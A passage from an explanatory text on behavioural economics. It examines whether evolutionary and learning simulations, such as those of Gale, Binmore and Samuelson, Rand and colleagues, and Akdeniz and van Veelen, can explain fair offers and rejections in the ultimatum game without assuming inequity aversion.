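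Pairs also chose the equal option more often when it was a compromise between two mirror-image unequal options (40 percent of the time) than when there was only one unequal option (35 percent). This difference was only just statistically significant, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Nash's four conditions. Changing the weights on envy, guilt or total gain cannot remove this conflict if a player's utility from an agreement doesn't depend on the other options available.

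## Simulations that produce fair offers without inequity aversion

So far, the models that best explain rejections let the responder's utility depend on more than money. Some theorists think this isn't needed. In their simulations, players copy or inherit strategies that earn well, and generous offers can spread even though no player cares about equality. If these simulations describe real bargainers, Camerer's second motive is unnecessary.

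### Why responders learn slowly

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models large populations of proposers and responders who keep meeting new partners. A strategy spreads if it earns more than average and declines otherwise.

In their simplest game, expressed here in dollars, the proposer divides $4 and can offer only $2 or $1. Responders always accept $2, but some refuse $1. A proposer who offers $1 keeps $3 if the responder accepts, so offering $2 earns him more whenever fewer than two thirds of responders would accept $1. Let x be the share of proposers who offer $2 and y the share of responders who would accept $1. Then

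rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The last factor in the second formula, 1 − x, is the share of proposers who offer $1. When 10 percent of them do, a responder who always refuses $1 gives up 10 cents per game on average. When 1 percent do, she gives up only one cent and has almost no reason to change. The long-run outcome depends on which side learns first.

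| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers who offer $2 at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Responders who would refuse $1 at the start | 75% | 50% |
| Proposers who offer $2 in the end | 100% | 0% |
| Responders who would refuse $1 in the end | 61% | 0% |

In the first population, low offers disappear before most responders have learned to accept them. In the second, the share of generous proposers rises to 59 percent, but by then two thirds of responders accept $1, and proposers go back to offering it.

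Gale and colleagues then let some players misread the game and choose at random. Because mistaken proposers keep making low offers, responders learn to accept them. Proposers learn to avoid low offers when some responders keep refusing them by mistake. When mistakes are rare, the generous outcome survives only if responders make them more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. Gale and colleagues think responders do make more mistakes, because people pay less attention when little money depends on their choice.

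In the full game, players divide 40 units and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. If every strategy is equally common at the start and proposers misread the game 1 percent of the time, the usual final offer depends on the responders' error rate.

| Responders who misread the game | Usual offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

When players make more errors as the money at stake falls, the usual offer is always 9 of the 40 units. Gale and colleagues warn against taking this number too seriously, since it depends on what responders choose when they make mistakes. It is also well below the 40 to 50 percent that people offer. Even a population that starts with equal splits ends up offering 10 units, or a quarter. Hardly any responder then refuses an offer, so the model can explain actual rejections only if players are still learning.

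The learning model has an advantage over inequity aversion in the Best Shot game, where two players pay for a shared good and only the larger contribution counts. In equilibrium the first player contributes little and earns 3.7, while the second pays for the good and earns 0.4. Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth found that people play roughly this way. In Gale and colleagues' simplified version, the second player can leave both with nothing by refusing to pay. A Fehr-Schmidt player refuses if her α is above about 0.12, as it is for 70 percent of people in the published distribution. In the learning model, the first player gives up his advantage only if nearly 90 percent of second players refuse, and random mistakes cannot keep refusals that common.

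Intentions could also explain the result. The first player's only alternative was to take the 0.4 himself, and Falk and his co-authors found fewer rejections when a proposer's alternative was equally bad for him.

### Habits from everyday bargaining

Ken Binmore attributes the higher offers in real experiments to habits people bring into the laboratory. In everyday bargaining they often meet again, have a reputation to protect, or can look for a better deal elsewhere, so refusing a poor offer makes sense. An experiment that resembles such a situation triggers the same response. Given enough time and enough money at stake, people adapt to the game they are actually playing.

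The ultimatum game is an awkward case for this view, because behaviour changes little with experience. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, concede that equal splits persist with high stakes and repeated play, but argue that every division of the money is a Nash equilibrium outcome, so people who arrive with a norm of equal division have little reason to change. In one of their simulations, proposers began by offering about 33 units out of 40. Offers stayed near that level for some 5,000 periods, far longer than the ten or so that experimenters usually consider ample for learning, and eventually settled at 10 units.

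If habits change this slowly, an ordinary experiment cannot distinguish them from fixed preferences. Binmore and Swierzbinski look for evidence in the experiment in which computers first accustomed people to a particular division. People accustomed to roughly 7.5 and 2.25 moved towards 4 each when that was the equilibrium, but those accustomed to 4 each moved little, if at all, towards an equilibrium of 8 and 2.

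Binmore and Swierzbinski model this by assuming that some players start with a norm and may abandon it each time someone refuses a proposal. They roughly reproduce the results by giving players a 60 percent chance of keeping an equal norm after a refusal, but only a 20 percent chance of keeping an unequal one. Assuming that players are more likely to keep equal norms looks much like assuming that they dislike inequality.

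Andreoni and Blanchard's experiment also suggests that slow learning is only part of the explanation. Responders halved their demands within ten days, but only when they were paid by rank, which removed fairness as a motive. Payment by rank may also have given them a stronger incentive to learn, but they could clearly learn within the length of an experiment.

### Selection with a lot of chance

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, rely more on chance. Their simulated population has 100 members, each with an offer and a minimum acceptable offer. In every generation, all members play each other in both roles. One member then dies, and a copy of another usually takes its place. Members with higher earnings are more likely to be copied, but only slightly when selection is weak. Sometimes the replacement gets a random strategy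 instead, called a mutation.

Mutations affect demands and offers differently. When mutations are rare, the population seldom contains more than two strategies at once. Suppose some members offer 40 percent of the sum and demand at least that much, while the others offer and demand 30 percent. When a more generous member makes an offer to a less generous one, the offer is accepted and she keeps 60 percent. When the roles are reversed, she refuses the 30 percent and both get nothing. She loses money by refusing, but over the two games she still earns 60 to her rival's 40, so her strategy can spread.

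When mutations are common, proposers face many different demands. If demands are spread evenly from zero to the whole sum, responders accept a share p with probability p. The proposer then earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when he offers half. With very weak selection, the most common offer and demand are

offer = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu)

demand = 1 / (2 + Nu)

where N is the size of the population, u is the mutation rate and Nu is above 1. With 100 members and a mutation rate of 2 percent, the most common strategy is to offer 37.5 percent and demand 25 percent.

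For a range of mutation rates and strengths of selection, the simulated averages fall within the ranges that Rand and colleagues consider usual in experiments with people, which are 30 to 50 percent for offers and 20 to 35 percent for demands.

Rand and colleagues also tested the idea online by surveying 140 people and having them divide 40 cents. Those who found it harder to tell which people in their daily lives were successful offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions less accurate offered more but did not demand more. The researchers had predicted both results, taking the first answer as a sign of weak selection and the second as a sign of frequent mutation. But two survey questions are a very indirect measure of the conditions in which someone learned to bargain.

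### Averages that match and distributions that do not

Rand and colleagues acknowledge that simulated offers vary more widely than real ones, and that some exceed half the sum, which real offers almost never do. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the match between simulated and real averages is also weak evidence. Offers and demands fall towards zero when selection dominates, but drift towards 50 percent when chance does, because random strategies average 50 percent. A modeler can therefore get almost any average in between by adjusting the strength of selection.

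Akdeniz and van Veelen reduced this upward pull by letting each mutation change an offer or demand by at most 10 percentage points. Average offers and demands fell, and selection had to be weaker still to bring them back to realistic levels. With very weak selection and rare mutations, nearly everyone in the population plays the same strategy at any given time, but that strategy changes over time across almost the whole range. In real groups, by contrast, differences between people are large and differences between groups are smaller. Simulated offers and demands also move almost independently, so the average offer is below the average demand nearly half the time.

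A further objection also applies to Gale and colleagues' model. If refusing an offer only costs money, the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, and each higher minimum should be rarer than the one below it. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from eight experiments and found more minimums between 25 and 50 percent of the sum than below 25 percent. They conclude that no model in which refusing never brings a benefit explains rejections. Their finding is less decisive against Binmore's account, because the minimums could reflect norms that people brought to the experiments.

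Rejections are hard to explain by randomness, even when the randomness is in individual choices. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, let each player's offers and demands vary around a personal average. Average offers rose because proposers needed a safety margin, but average demands stayed low. Demands rose only when the game had about an 80 percent or higher chance of continuing after a refusal, in which case refusing is no longer a sacrifice. Ichinose and Sayama do not present their model as the main explanation of human fairness.

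### Rejection as a response to regret

In *Ultimatum game*, Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023) propose that a responder refuses an offer when she regrets losing it less than the proposer regrets not making a better one. They regard refusal as a rational punishment that can force proposers to improve their offers in the long run.

Suppose a proposer with $10 can offer $2 or $5. In the simplest version of the model, regret equals the money lost. A responder who refuses $2 loses $2, while the proposer loses the $5 he could have kept by offering an equal split. Her regret is smaller than his, so she refuses. If his alternative was to offer $8 instead of $5, he could have kept only $2. Her regret is then no smaller than his, so she accepts.

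Falk and his co-authors found the same difference. But the regret model assumes that responders always accept the best offer available, so it cannot explain why some refused even when the proposer had no alternative.

In the general version, large losses cause more than proportional regret. A difference of x dollars causes regret of sinh(x/β), where β determines how large x must be before regret grows noticeably faster than x. The table applies the model to a proposer who can offer 20 or 60 percent of the sum, with β set at $2. If he makes the low offer too often, the responder can refuse it often enough to leave him with more regret than she has. The last column shows how often he can make the low offer without letting her do this.

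| Sum to divide | Low offer | High offer | How often the proposer can safely make the low offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | $3 | Never |
| $10 | $2 | $6 | 53% |
| $20 | $4 | $12 | 86% |
| $40 | $8 | $24 | 98% |

Higher stakes thus strengthen the proposer's position. In the simplest version of the model, however, multiplying all the amounts by the same factor does not change the share offered. Aleksanyan and colleagues suggest that this version fits a 1996 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith, in which offers rose roughly in proportion to the sum. Since the model allows either result, experiments with higher stakes can do little to confirm it.

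The model's more distinctive prediction is that a richer responder should demand more, because losing an offer matters less to her. A responder twice as rich as the proposer can insist on the better of two offers even when it leaves him only slightly more than a third of the sum. Aleksanyan and colleagues think a fair-minded responder would demand less in this position, and they propose experiments with players of unequal wealth to test this.

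The model's weakness is that a responder in a one-round game with a stranger cannot benefit in the long run from rejecting an offer. Abbink and colleagues found that responders still rejected many offers when proposers never learned of their replies. These responders may have been punishing out of habit, but then the model can explain their refusals only with the help of Binmore's account.

### Self-interested offers and dictators' gifts

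*Strategic Self-Interest Can Explain Seemingly 'Fair' Offers in the Ultimatum Game* (Wells and Rand, 2013) makes a narrower claim, about proposers only. In Rand and colleagues' summary of the argument, many responders refuse low offers, so an equal split may earn the proposer the most. Blanco and colleagues' students faced this situation. But the argument takes the rejections as given, so a fairness motive, or something like it, is still needed to explain why responders refuse low offers, even if it isn't needed to explain why proposers make fair ones.

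Dictators' gifts are harder to explain by self-interest, since most dictators give something even though the recipient cannot refuse. Gale and colleagues' argument about weak pressure to learn does not explain them either, because a responder who would refuse $1 loses nothing until someone offers $1, whereas a dictator who gives $3 loses $3 every time. Smaldino, Schank and Miller (2015), in *Evolution of fairness in the dictator game by multilevel selection*, call these gifts the most perplexing results on fairness and developed a separate model in which selection acts at more than one level.

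Binmore could reply that dictators also follow a norm from outside the laboratory. He could say the same of responders who reject offers in one-round games. Their rejections show that they are not calculating their future earnings, but they could be acting from either habit or preference.

The fixed payments in Goeree and Holt's experiment are a better test of the simulations. In Gale and colleagues' model, a fixed payment adds the same amount to every strategy's earnings, so it doesn't affect which strategies spread. In the experiment, however, people's offers did respond to the payments.

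### Explaining a preference or denying it

An evolutionary model can also explain why people have a taste for fairness. Rand and colleagues suggest that generosity and anger at low offers may be how people carry out strategies that selection favoured. If so, a responder really does dislike a low offer, and an economist can still describe her with an envy parameter. Such a model is compatible with a hybrid one because it explains the origin of a motive that the hybrid model takes as given.

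Gale and colleagues regard anger and judgments of fairness as by-products of learned behaviour. They think people would call a different division fair if they had learned it, and an economist would then have to fit a different utility function to the same people. This view conflicts with the Fehr-Schmidt model, whose parameters are supposed to stay the same when someone moves to a new game, but not with Camerer's looser claim that responders care about fairness when they make their choice.

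Selection can favour social preferences even when it depends only on a player's own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of learning in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Selfish learners changed their strategy only to raise their own payoff. The others tried to raise the total payoff or, when payoffs were far apart, to reduce the gap. In many games, this second way of learning could spread among selfish learners if players changed how they learned more slowly than they changed strategies. These were not bargaining games, but a concern for equality that arose in such games might then influence bargaining.

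In *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) found that fairness evolves if proposers can learn which offers a responder has accepted before. Each refusal still costs the responder money, but being known for refusing low offers brings her better ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen show that this works even if proposers recognize such responders only some of the time. Theirs is the only kind of model in their comparison that is consistent with the minimum offers real people accept.

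A genuine dislike of unfair offers would help a responder here, because it commits her to refusing them even when she would earn more by accepting. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that this commitment should also make responders care whether the proposer was responsible for a low offer. That fits Blount's finding that people accept unequal offers more readily from a computer.
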